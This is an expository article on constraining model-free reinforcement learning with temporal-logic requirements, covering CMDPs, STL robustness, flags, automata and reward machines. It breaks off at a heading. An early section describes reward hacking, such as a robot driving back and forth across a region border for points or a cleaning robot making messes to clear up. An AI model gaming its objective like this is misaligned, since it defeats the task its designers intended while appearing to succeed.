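# Temporal-logic requirements as constraints in model-free reinforcement learning

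## The training problem and the logic needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the pump never runs dry" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Computer scientists have long used it to specify and check programs. Researchers in robotics and control combine the two. A designer writes the requirement as a formula, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that meets it. This approach helps most where nobody has an accurate mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

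### Why a single hand-written reward describes the task badly

A robot may have to keep visiting two regions, A and B, while using little fuel. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) required visits to each region every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission. In *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) added the fuel goal, since in practice an operator wants to meet the requirement with as little fuel as possible.

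A designer might first give the robot one point for every step spent in A or B and subtract the fuel used. The best behaviour under that reward is to drive to the nearer region and park. If the robot gets points only for entering a region, it can collect them by driving back and forth across the border of A. Giving points for A only when the last region visited was B prevents this, but the reward then depends on the past as well as the present, and it still contains no deadline. The robot could patrol very slowly to save fuel, and whether it does so depends on how many points the designer gives for each visit and subtracts for each litre of fuel.

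Exploiting such loopholes is usually called reward hacking. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, cite the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it clears up, and so may learn to make messes first. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, attribute the problem to the common practice of defining reward as a weighted sum of terms. The meaning of the sum depends on its weights, so a higher total need not mean that the robot has done more of the task. In their example, a robot must set an oven's temperature, preheat it, and only then open the door, but rewarding the steps separately does not specify their order.

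Finding workable weights also gets harder quickly as requirements accumulate. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a simulated navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Each requirement entered the reward as a penalty with its own weight, and the researchers tried seven values per weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced an agent that met it, and many of those agents also navigated well. With the lava requirement added, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have included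 a few more successes, but even with seven values per weight, each added requirement multiplies the number of training runs by seven.

For some tasks, no choice of weights would help. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks, in some environments, cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. Temporal logic can express some further tasks, but not all. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of behaviours that each can produce. It found that linear temporal logic is one of five that can each express a task that the other four cannot. In the patrol robot's case, a true-or-false formula can cap fuel at a fixed amount, but it cannot rank two patrols that both satisfy it.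 This is why there is interest in keeping a reward for fuel and stating the visits separately.

### Decision processes, with and without a constraint

The standard model of the training problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

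A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that chooses actions, here by giving each action a probability in each state. In most current work a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ computes those probabilities, and training consists of changing $\theta$. Following a policy produces a run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return of the run is its discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

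With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because the environment and the policy are both random, the goal is to maximise the expected return $J_R(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the runs that $\pi$ generates.

Learning is model-free when the algorithm uses only sampled runs and neither knows nor estimates $P$. The earliest work on optimal control under temporal-logic requirements assumed that $P$ was known. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011), which its authors believed to be the first attempt of its kind, used dynamic programming. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013), also assuming $P$ was known, minimised the average cost between visits for a task very close to the patrol, "Keep visiting A and then B and always avoid C".

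A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second sum. Alongside the reward there is a cost $C(s,a)$ with its own expected discounted sum $J_C(\pi)$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is a threshold that the designer sets. A policy that respects the threshold is feasible. The form is still in everyday use: *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains against a reward return and a cost return of just this kind. Note that the threshold applies to an average. A policy that burns 5 litres on half its runs and 15 on the other half meets a limit of 10, although half the runs exceed it.

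Constraints can also make it necessary for the best policy to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. Suppose a single decision offers action $a$, with reward 1 and cost 1, and action $b$, with reward 0 and cost 0, under a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. Always choosing $a$ breaks the limit and always choosing $b$ earns 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin meets the limit and earns an expected reward of 0.5. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proved that, when a feasible policy exists, a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions in total than a policy with one action per state.

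In general, we cannot replace the constraint with a better-designed reward, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, following an argument by Szepesvári. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fuel limit is 10 litres on average. Plan X uses 10 litres and earns a reward of 5, while plan Y uses 14 litres and earns 8. Y is over the limit, so X is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides between each plan and a third, Z, which uses 4 litres and earns 1. The X-or-Z lottery averages 7 litres and earns 3 on average, and the Y-or-Z lottery averages 9 litres and earns 4.5. Both are within the limit, so the lottery containing Y is now better. If plans were ranked by a single expected sum of rewards, mixing in Z would add the same amount to both sides and could never reverse the order. A reward with a fixed penalty weight on fuel is still a single sum, so it cannot reproduce the reversal.

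### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in a 1977 paper. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are true-or-false facts about a state, such as "the robot is in A". A labelling function lists the facts that hold in each state. A formula combines propositions with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "implies" and operators for time. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines these time operators. "Always $\varphi$", written $G\varphi$, requires $\varphi$ to hold at the present step and every later one. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $F\varphi$, requires $\varphi$ to hold at the present step or some later one. "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", written $\varphi\, U\, \psi$, requires $\psi$ to become true at some point and $\varphi$ to hold at every step until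 then. A fourth operator, "next", refers to the following step.

Much of the expressive power comes from nesting. $F G\, A$ means that the robot eventually enters A and never leaves again. Swapping the two operators gives $G F\, A$: at every moment another visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot visits A infinitely often. The patrol, with a forbidden region C added, becomes

$$G F\, A \;\wedge\; G F\, B \;\wedge\; G \neg C.$$

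An ordering requirement is just as short: $(\neg B)\, U\, A$ keeps the robot out of B until it has reached A. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar patrol task, in which the agent must circulate among three regions (red, yellow and green) forever and stay out of a blue one.

LTL formulas apply to infinite runs, but training produces only finite ones. A single step into C violates $G\neg C$, and a single visit to A satisfies $F A$. No finite run can settle $G F\, A$, because the formula depends on whether visits to A continue forever. Researchers address this by translating the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress during the run.

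The patrol formula also has no deadline, so a robot that visits each region once a year forever satisfies it. A designer can express a short deadline by chaining "next" operators, but "within 100 steps" would need a hundred of them. For tasks with real time limits, Ikemoto and Ushio, like many others, use a different logic.

### Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) changes LTL in two places. The true-or-false facts become inequalities $\mu(s) \ge 0$ on real-valued quantities such as position or speed, and each temporal operator carries a time interval $[a,b]$, counted from the present moment. Aksaray and colleagues place region A between positions 5 and 6 on a line and region B between 1 and 2, and write their patrol as

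$$\Phi = G_{[0,7]}\big(F_{[0,3]}(5 < s < 6) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,3]}(1 < s < 2)\big).$$

At every moment from minute 0 to minute 7, the robot must reach both A and B within the next 3 minutes.

Many learning methods accept only part of the language. Aksaray and colleagues allow two layers of temporal operators. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses "eventually" and "always" over bounded intervals, but not "until". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles the full language, including "until" and intervals with no upper bound.

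Li, Vasile and Belta object that STL, as they describe it, requires a time bound on every temporal operator, even though someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge seldom cares exactly how long each movement takes. A badly chosen bound can make the task impossible for a robot that could otherwise do it. Their alternative, truncated linear temporal logic, keeps STL's inequalities, drops the required time bounds and can be evaluated on finite runs of any length.

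Inequalities make it possible to measure the margin of success or failure as well as the bare verdict. The robustness $\rho$ of a formula at time $t$ follows from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Satisfied at time $t$ when | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu(s) \ge 0$ | the inequality holds at $t$ | $\mu(s_t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ fails at $t$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | both hold at $t$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
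| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | at least one holds at $t$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | minimum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over those $t'$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | maximum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over those $t'$ |
| $\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\, \psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some such $t'$, and $\varphi$ at every step from $t$ up to $t'$ | maximum over $t'$ of the smaller of $\rho(\psi,t')$ and the lowest $\rho(\varphi,t'')$ for $t \le t'' < t'$ |

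"And" and "always" take the minimum because one failure makes them false, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success makes them true. Positive robustness means the run satisfies the formula, and negative robustness means the run violates it. Conventions differ at exactly zero. The size of the number is a margin, so a run with robustness 0.35 still satisfies the formula after any disturbance that shifts the signal by less than 0.35.

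Li, Ma and Belta work through a small case. The requirement is that $s$ is eventually between 5 and 10, and the run passes through the states 11, 6 and 7. "Between 5 and 10" is a conjunction of $s > 5$ and $s < 10$, so its value at each step is the smaller of $s - 5$ and $10 - s$:

| State | $s-5$ | $10-s$ | Value at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

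"Eventually" takes the largest of −1, 1 and 2, so the robustness is 2. Over the same states, "always" would take the smallest, −1, which indicates a violation. The score of 2 comes entirely from the last state, so replacing the 11 with 50 would not change it.

As an example of "until", suppose a robot must keep more than 2 litres of fuel in its tank until it reaches a depot. The tank holds 5, 3 and 1 litres at three successive steps, so the fuel margins are 3, 1 and −1. The depot condition has values −4, −1 and 2. The score for arriving at a given step is the smaller of the depot value at that step and the lowest earlier fuel margin. This gives −4 for the first step, which has no earlier margin, −1 for the second (the smaller of −1 and 3) and 1 for the third (the smaller of 2 and 1). The largest score is 1, which is positive, so the run succeeds. The fuel margin of −1 at the third step doesn't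 count because the fuel condition no longer applies once the robot arrives.

For their patrol formula, Aksaray and colleagues compare a run with robustness 0.35 to one with robustness −1, which misses region B during the first three minutes. Each region is one unit wide, so no run can score above 0.5, the margin at a region's centre. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale of the inequalities. If one inequality is in metres and another in litres, taking the minimum compares the two numbers directly, and changing the units can change which inequality sets the score.

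How long must a run be before anyone can judge it? The horizon of a formula, $hrz$, is the length of time needed to reach a verdict, and it too follows from the parts. An inequality has horizon 0. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged, while "and" and "or" take the longer of their two. For the temporal operators,

$$hrz(G_{[a,b]}\varphi) = hrz(F_{[a,b]}\varphi) = b + hrz(\varphi).$$

In the patrol formula, each inner "eventually" has a horizon of 3 minutes and the outer "always" adds 7, for a total of 10 minutes. If visits are due every 100 steps and the outer interval is 900 steps, the total horizon is 1,000 steps. The inner horizon indicates how much recent history the policy may need to choose its next action.

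### Three problems to solve

The satisfaction probability of a policy $\pi$, written $\Pr(\pi \models \varphi)$, is the probability that a run it generates satisfies the specification $\varphi$. Researchers have combined this quantity, robustness and return into three optimisation problems.

One leaves the return out and maximises satisfaction alone, in either of two versions:

$$\max_\pi \Pr(\pi \models \varphi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\rho(\text{run}, \varphi)].$$

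Aksaray and colleagues state two versions of the problem for STL, maximising either expected robustness or the probability of satisfaction. Li, Ma and Belta maximise expected robustness, while *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose one policy has robustness 2 on 40% of its runs and −0.5 on the rest, while another has robustness 0.2 on every run. The first has the higher expected robustness, 0.5 against 0.2, but violates the specification on 60% of its runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore reject expected robustness as an objective and use it only as an extra evaluation measure. The probability of satisfaction, however, counts a run that barely satisfies the specification the same as one that satisfies it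 by a wide margin. To reward wider margins, Bozkurt and colleagues compute the probability as if small random disturbances affected each inequality.

The patrol robot needs fuel in the problem as well. The threshold problem maximises return among policies that are reliable enough:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\pi \models \varphi) \ge p.$$

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, pose the problem with a cost to minimise, typically related to fuel consumption or smooth motion. If each run scores 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, the expected score is $\Pr(\pi \models \varphi)$, so the constraint fits the CMDP form. To award that score at the last step, the state must carry some memory of the run. Ikemoto and Ushio start with the stricter requirement that the run must satisfy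 the formula, then replace it with a threshold on an expected score that they can estimate during training.

The priority problem has no $p$. It first collects the policies with the highest satisfaction probability that any policy attains, and then picks the one with the highest return among them:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^*} J_R(\pi), \qquad \Pi^* = \{\pi : \Pr(\pi \models \varphi) \text{ is as high as possible}\}.$$

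*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) states the training problem with a cost to minimise, while Shah and colleagues use a return to maximise. They also warn that $\Pi^*$ may be empty, which happens when policies can get arbitrarily close to the best probability but none reaches it.

Four imaginary patrol policies show how the problems part ways:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected fuel (litres) |
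|---|---|---|
| W | 0.99 | 50 |
| X | 0.99 | 40 |
| Y | 0.97 | 20 |
| Z | 0.80 | 12 |

Maximising satisfaction probability alone leaves W and X tied. The priority problem breaks the tie in favour of X. The threshold problem with $p = 0.95$ selects Y, which burns half as much fuel as X but fails two more times in every hundred runs.

Maximising satisfaction alone suits tasks where the formula covers everything that matters, such as parking in a bay without touching anything. For the patrol, and for most work in which running costs matter, the threshold problem is the natural choice if the operator can specify a tolerable failure rate. Some policy must also be able to reach the threshold $p$. Kalagarla and colleagues assume that one can, but the designer may not know this in an unfamiliar environment. The priority problem doesn't require the designer to choose $p$, but it allows any amount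 of extra fuel to be used for the smallest gain in probability. That is defensible when a violation means an injury, but hard to justify when it means a late visit to region B.

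## Giving the policy the memory a temporal requirement needs

A temporal requirement can make the right action depend on the past. Ikemoto and Ushio give the example of a system that moves along a line. At every step from 0 to 10, it must visit both a left region (−2.5 to 0) and a right region (0 to 2.5) within the next 3 steps. Suppose it is now at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it last visited the left region three steps ago and must return there on the next step. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it was in the left region one step ago and can stay in the right region for two more steps.

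A policy that receives only the current position has to treat the two cases alike. Here it could still meet the requirement by going left every time, though with extra movement. That approach fails on a longer patrol, because a robot halfway along the corridor between A and B should continue towards whichever region it visited less recently, and it cannot tell which one that is from its position alone.

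The best action can also depend on how much time is left. Aksaray and colleagues consider an agent at position 2 that must get past position 3 at some point during its mission. With one step left, it should head straight there, but at the start it may do better to go elsewhere first. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore let the policy use a different rule at each time step. Aksaray and colleagues instead change the objective so that the policy can ignore the time left.

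The usual way to supply the missing history is to augment the environment's state with some memory of the run. With enough memory, the augmented state has the Markov property again, so standard algorithms for MDPs and CMDPs apply.

### A window of recent states

The simplest memory is a list of the last $\tau$ states. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adopted it because an automaton that ignores time cannot check STL's time bounds. Aksaray and colleagues set the length of the window to

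$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{hrz(\phi)}{\Delta t} \right\rceil + 1,$$

where $\phi$ is the formula inside the outermost "always" or "eventually" and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The extra 1 is there because both ends of an interval count: 3 minutes sampled once a minute contain four states. At each step the agent drops the oldest state from the window and appends the newest. Early in a run there is too little history to fill the window. Aksaray and colleagues leave the missing places empty, while Ikemoto and Ushio fill them with copies of the first state.

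The window's length depends on the deadline inside the formula, not on the length of the mission. For the 10-minute patrol with visits every 3 minutes, $\tau$ is 4 rather than 11. This is enough because the outermost operator repeats the same inner test at every step. Measuring how well a run tolerates shifts in time takes more memory, so *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lengthens the window by another $\delta$ steps.

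An environment with $m$ states has up to $m^\tau$ windows. Limits on movement reduce this number, but it still grows exponentially with $\tau$. On a 16-cell grid with $\tau = 3$, Aksaray and colleagues counted 676 possible windows instead of $16^3 = 4{,}096$, because the agent can move only to neighbouring cells.

### One counter per sub-formula

Most of a window is irrelevant to the next decision. For "visit A within 3 steps", all that matters is how long ago the last visit was. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replaced the window with a single number, or flag, for each sub-formula. Kalagarla and colleagues use whole numbers for their flags, which makes the rules easy to follow. Each flag $f$ starts at 0, and the agent updates it after every new state:

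| Sub-formula | New flag if $\varphi$ holds in the new state | New flag if $\varphi$ fails | Sub-formula true over the last $T+1$ states when |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_{[0,T]}\varphi$ | $T+1$ | $\max(f-1,\ 0)$ | $f > 0$ |
| $G_{[0,T]}\varphi$ | $\min(f,\ T)+1$ | 0 | $f = T+1$ |

The "eventually" flag is a countdown that refills whenever $\varphi$ holds. The "always" flag counts consecutive successes, and a single failure resets it.

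The next table applies these rules to the system on the line, with $T = 3$. The first four positions come from the first history above, and the rest are invented. The last column adds an invented "always" condition, that the position stays at or below 1.2.

| Step | Position | "Eventually left" | "Eventually right" | "Always at most 1.2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
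| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At step 3 the left flag is 1, so the next state must be on the left. The second history above also ends at 1.5, but with a left flag of 3, so the policy can now respond differently to the two histories. At step 8 the left flag reaches 0 because the system has spent steps 5 to 8 away from the left region, which violates the patrol requirement. The "always" flag reaches its target of 4 at step 7, after four consecutive positions at or below 1.2. A low "always" flag before step 3 does not count as a failure, because fewer than four states have occurred.

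These flags cover the inner formula, and Kalagarla and colleagues add one more variable for the outermost operator. In this example, the variable is undefined until the run has reached its fourth state. After that, for "always", it records whether the inner formula has held every time so far, and for "eventually", whether it has held at least once. At the end of the run, the variable equals 1 exactly when the run satisfies the specification, so it provides the end-of-run score for the CMDP constraint.

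Venkataraman and colleagues measured the savings on a 36-cell grid with nine actions, where the agent had to keep visiting two regions within $h$ steps. They used Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for every pair of state and action. Each training run lasted 10,000 episodes:

| $h$ | Table entries with flags | Table entries with windows | Minutes with flags | Minutes with windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
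| 2 | 2,916 | about 17,000 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 8,100 | about 1 million | 18 | 290 |
| 5 | 11,664 | about 8.1 million | 24 | array too large to run |

Even at $h = 2$, the agent with windows needed about ten times as much training to do as well as the agent with flags.

A flag records when a condition held but not by what margin, so it gives a true-or-false result but no robustness score. Each added sub-formula also multiplies the size of the table. Two 100-step countdowns have about 10,000 joint values, and ten have about $10^{20}$. A neural network avoids this growth because each countdown adds only one input.

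### When the time bounds differ

Ikemoto and Ushio rescaled the flags to run from −0.5 to 0.5 so that they suit neural networks. In a patrol with a 100-state window, visiting a region sets its flag to 0.5, and each step outside it lowers the flag by 0.01. They also showed that the augmented state keeps the Markov property if all the sub-formulas' time intervals end at the same point, because each new flag then depends only on the old flag and the new state. Kalagarla and colleagues assume equal intervals.

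The property can fail when the sub-formulas' intervals have different end points. Suppose the longest interval ends at 7, so the window holds eight states, numbered 0 (oldest) to 7 (current), and another sub-formula, $F_{[2,4]}(x \ge 0)$, examines states 2, 3 and 4. At the next step, the state in place 5 moves into place 4. The new flag therefore depends on where the system was two steps ago, which neither the current state nor the old flag records, so two agents with the same current state and flag could take the same action and end up with different flags.

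Adding some of the history back to the input fixes this. In this example, the input must include the states in places 5 and 6 as well as the current one. In general, a gap of $d$ steps between the latest and earliest end points requires the last $d$ states, counting the current one, so a gap of one step needs no past states. If region A had a deadline of 99 steps and region B one of 49, the gap of 50 would require 50 states and bring back most of the window's disadvantages.

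For a patrol, a designer can avoid this by checking each region's deadline separately, with a countdown that uses only the current state, because "always (P and Q)" means the same as "always P, and always Q". Separate checks do not work for "eventually (P and Q)", because both parts must hold from the same starting moment.

### What compression does for learning

A window contains everything the flags do and more, so a sufficiently good learner should manage with either. Ikemoto and Ushio tested whether theirs could, using a simulated two-wheeled robot. From every step from 0 to 900, the robot had to visit both of two regions within the next 99 steps. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading, so a window of 100 states gives the network 300 inputs. The version with flags has five inputs, which are the three current state values and one flag per region. Both versions used the same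 actor-critic algorithm with a learned multiplier, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds.

Only the version with five inputs learned. With 300 inputs, the agent's score for meeting the requirement did not improve during training. The test covers one task, one algorithm and a small network (two hidden layers of 256 units), so it does not rule out success with 300 inputs given a larger network or longer training. But since the two versions differed only in their inputs, the result is good evidence that the form of the memory can determine whether training works.

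### Tracking an LTL formula with an automaton

The patrol in LTL has no deadlines, so its memory doesn't need to count anything. An automaton with four states is enough for $G F\, A \wedge G F\, B \wedge G\neg C$: "waiting for A", "waiting for B", "round complete" and "failed". A visit to A moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and a visit to B then completes the round. The next round starts at once, and any entry into C leads permanently to "failed". The automaton accepts a run that passes through "round complete" infinitely often, which is called the Büchi condition. The robot may visit the regions in any order, because a visit to B that comes too early leaves the automaton in "waiting for A", and the robot will still complete rounds if it keeps returning to both regions.

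The agent runs the automaton alongside the environment, forming a product whose augmented state is a pair $(s, b)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. After an action, the environment moves to $s'$ with its usual, unknown probability. The automaton then reads which propositions hold in $s'$ and moves to the corresponding $b'$. Learning remains model-free because the designer knows the automaton in advance and the agent needs only the labels of the states it visits.

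A translator can derive such automata by tracking what remains to be satisfied after each step. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) uses this idea as a building block. For example, the formula $(\neg B)\, U\, A$ forbids B until the robot has reached A. A step in neither region leaves the formula unchanged, a step in A reduces it to "true", and a step in B alone reduces it to "false". These three formulas are the automaton's states.

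The formula $F G\, A$ requires the robot to eventually stay in A forever, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it, however large. A nondeterministic automaton can, by guessing when the final stay in A has begun. Such guesses are generally a problem for control because the best guess may depend on future events, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Deterministic Rabin automata avoid guessing, but their acceptance rule also lists transitions that may occur only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues showed that earlier methods, which turned this rule directly into rewards, can miss the best policy.

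The common compromise is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses. It has an initial part and a deterministic part, and all its accepting states are in the deterministic part. To accept a run, the automaton must jump from the initial part to the deterministic part, and it can never go back. For $F G\, A$, the initial part is a single waiting state. After the jump, the automaton stays in an accepting state while the robot is in A and fails permanently once the robot leaves.

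Shah and colleagues add jump actions to the robot's ordinary ones, so the policy chooses when to jump. A jump changes $b$ but not $s$. The policy can drive the robot into A, jump, and keep it there. Jumping too early makes the run fail, and a run without a jump never counts as a success.

Some automata of this type can make the satisfaction probability in the product lower than it is in the original environment. For example, an automaton might make the policy choose a "heads" or "tails" branch before a coin toss, even though either result satisfies the task. The policy guesses correctly only half the time, so the probability in the product is 0.5 instead of 1. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton suitable when the best policy in the product also achieves the highest satisfaction probability in the original environment, and they use a translation that guarantees this.

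In the worst case, the number of states in a limit-deterministic or deterministic Rabin automaton grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, and Esparza and colleagues' translations match this optimal bound. By their count, a formula with $n$ sub-formulas (not counting those that join others with "and" or "or") has at most $2^{2^n}$ remainders, which is 256 for $n = 3$ and about 4 billion for $n = 5$. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) obtains a doubly exponential bound for deterministic parity automata, a related type, even when formulas can refer to the past. Everyday tasks such as the patrol need only a handful of states, but deadlines can require many more. To track "within 100 steps", the automaton, like a flag, needs roughly one state for each step remaining.

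### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Flags handle only limited nesting, and the automata above have no clocks. In 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues introduced reward machines that combine the two approaches to cover all of STL. A reward machine is an automaton that supplies both memory and reward. Theirs starts from a timed automaton, which has states called locations and a clock that transitions can test or reset. The clock measures real time, so observations need not arrive at regular intervals.

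When the automaton reaches an "or", the policy uses an extra action, much like a jump, to choose a branch. At an "and", the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed, and a copy that starts a new deadline gets a fresh clock. The memory is a list with one entry per clock value. Each entry also holds a set of weights over the locations, because the method assumes small disturbances, which make a position near a boundary count as partly inside and partly outside.

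In Bozkurt and colleagues' worked example, a robot must eventually reach the region from 3 to 5 and, from then on, return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The robot starts at position 1.4, where the policy commits to the second part of the task and all the weight moves to a "monitoring" location.

1. The robot reaches 3.1, only 0.1 inside the boundary, which the method counts as 60% inside. The other 40% counts as a departure and splits equally between continued monitoring and a new deadline. Monitoring now has weight 0.8, and a second entry, with its clock at 0, has weight 0.2.
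2. At 5.0, exactly on the boundary, the position counts as half inside. The second entry's clock reads 0.9, still within the limit, so half of its weight counts as a successful return and the other half keeps waiting. Monitoring drops to 0.6, and a third entry opens with weight 0.2.
3. At 3.8 the robot is well inside. The third entry's clock reads 0.3, so its whole weight succeeds. The second entry's clock reads 1.2, so the 0.1 still waiting there fails permanently.

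The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in accepting locations, which is 0.9 at the end of this example.

The list can grow without limit, since each new deadline may need its own entry. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries in their experiments and count any weight that does not fit as failed. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for a suitable LTL automaton. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1, but a smaller return gives only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Nobody knows whether every STL formula has a timed automaton whose "or" choices are as harmless as suitable jumps.

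Bozkurt and colleagues compared their reward machine with windows of 5, 50 and 500 past signal values, and with a recurrent network that learns its own summary of the past. They tested each on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In the easier specification, the agent had to reach two targets in order without leaving a safe interval. With the reward machine, the agent quickly learned policies that succeeded on every run, and the alternatives matched this on only one of the five tasks. The harder specification also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either target. The reward machine still gave optimal or nearly optimal success rates on this specification, while the other methods did much worse than on the easier one.

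This comparison changed the reward as well as the memory, because the agents with windows and recurrent networks trained on robustness scores. It therefore shows that the combination works better, but not how much of the gain comes from the memory. Ikemoto and Ushio's test changed only the inputs, so it isolates the effect of memory better, though on a single task.

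## Turning satisfaction into a quantity that can be constrained

A CMDP puts its threshold on the expected sum of a per-step signal. Satisfaction depends on the whole run, and no single step of a patrol can establish it. The designer therefore has to choose what signal the agent receives at each step. One choice makes the expected sum exactly equal to the satisfaction probability. Others give the agent more to learn from, but some of them let a policy meet the threshold while violating the specification on every run.

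### One signal at the end of the run

For bounded STL formulas, Kalagarla and colleagues constrain the satisfaction probability directly. Their signal is 0 at every step except the last, where it takes the value of the outermost operator's variable, so its expected sum is the satisfaction probability. Requiring this expected sum to be at least $p$ expresses the threshold problem exactly as a CMDP.

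Kalagarla and colleagues tested the reduction on two small grids, where a robot moved as intended with probability 0.93. Straight moves cost 1, diagonal moves cost 2 and resting was free. In the first task, the robot had to reach a corner region within 7 steps and still be there one step later. In the second, it had to keep visiting two cells within 2 steps. The researchers estimated each trained policy's satisfaction probability and cost from 10,000 runs. They also computed the lowest possible cost separately, using the true transition probabilities:

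| Task | Threshold | Measured satisfaction | Lowest possible cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and stay | 0.5 | 0.501 | 5.881 | 6.284 |
| Reach and stay | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.494 | 7.589 |
| Patrol | 0.7 | 0.702 | 16.875 | 17.215 |

With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so 0.897 is consistent with a true value of 0.9. The table also shows that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first task increases the lowest possible cost by 27%.

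The reduction relies on an undiscounted sum, but most deep reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a signal at step 1,000 is multiplied by about 0.000043. A threshold of 0.95 would become about 0.000041, and policies with satisfaction probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 would differ by about two millionths. Multiplying the final signal by about 23,000 restores the original scale, but the agent must then learn from one very large signal at the end of each successful run. The signal is also 0 for every failed run, however close the run came to satisfying the requirement, so early in training it may be 0 on every run.

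### Expected robustness

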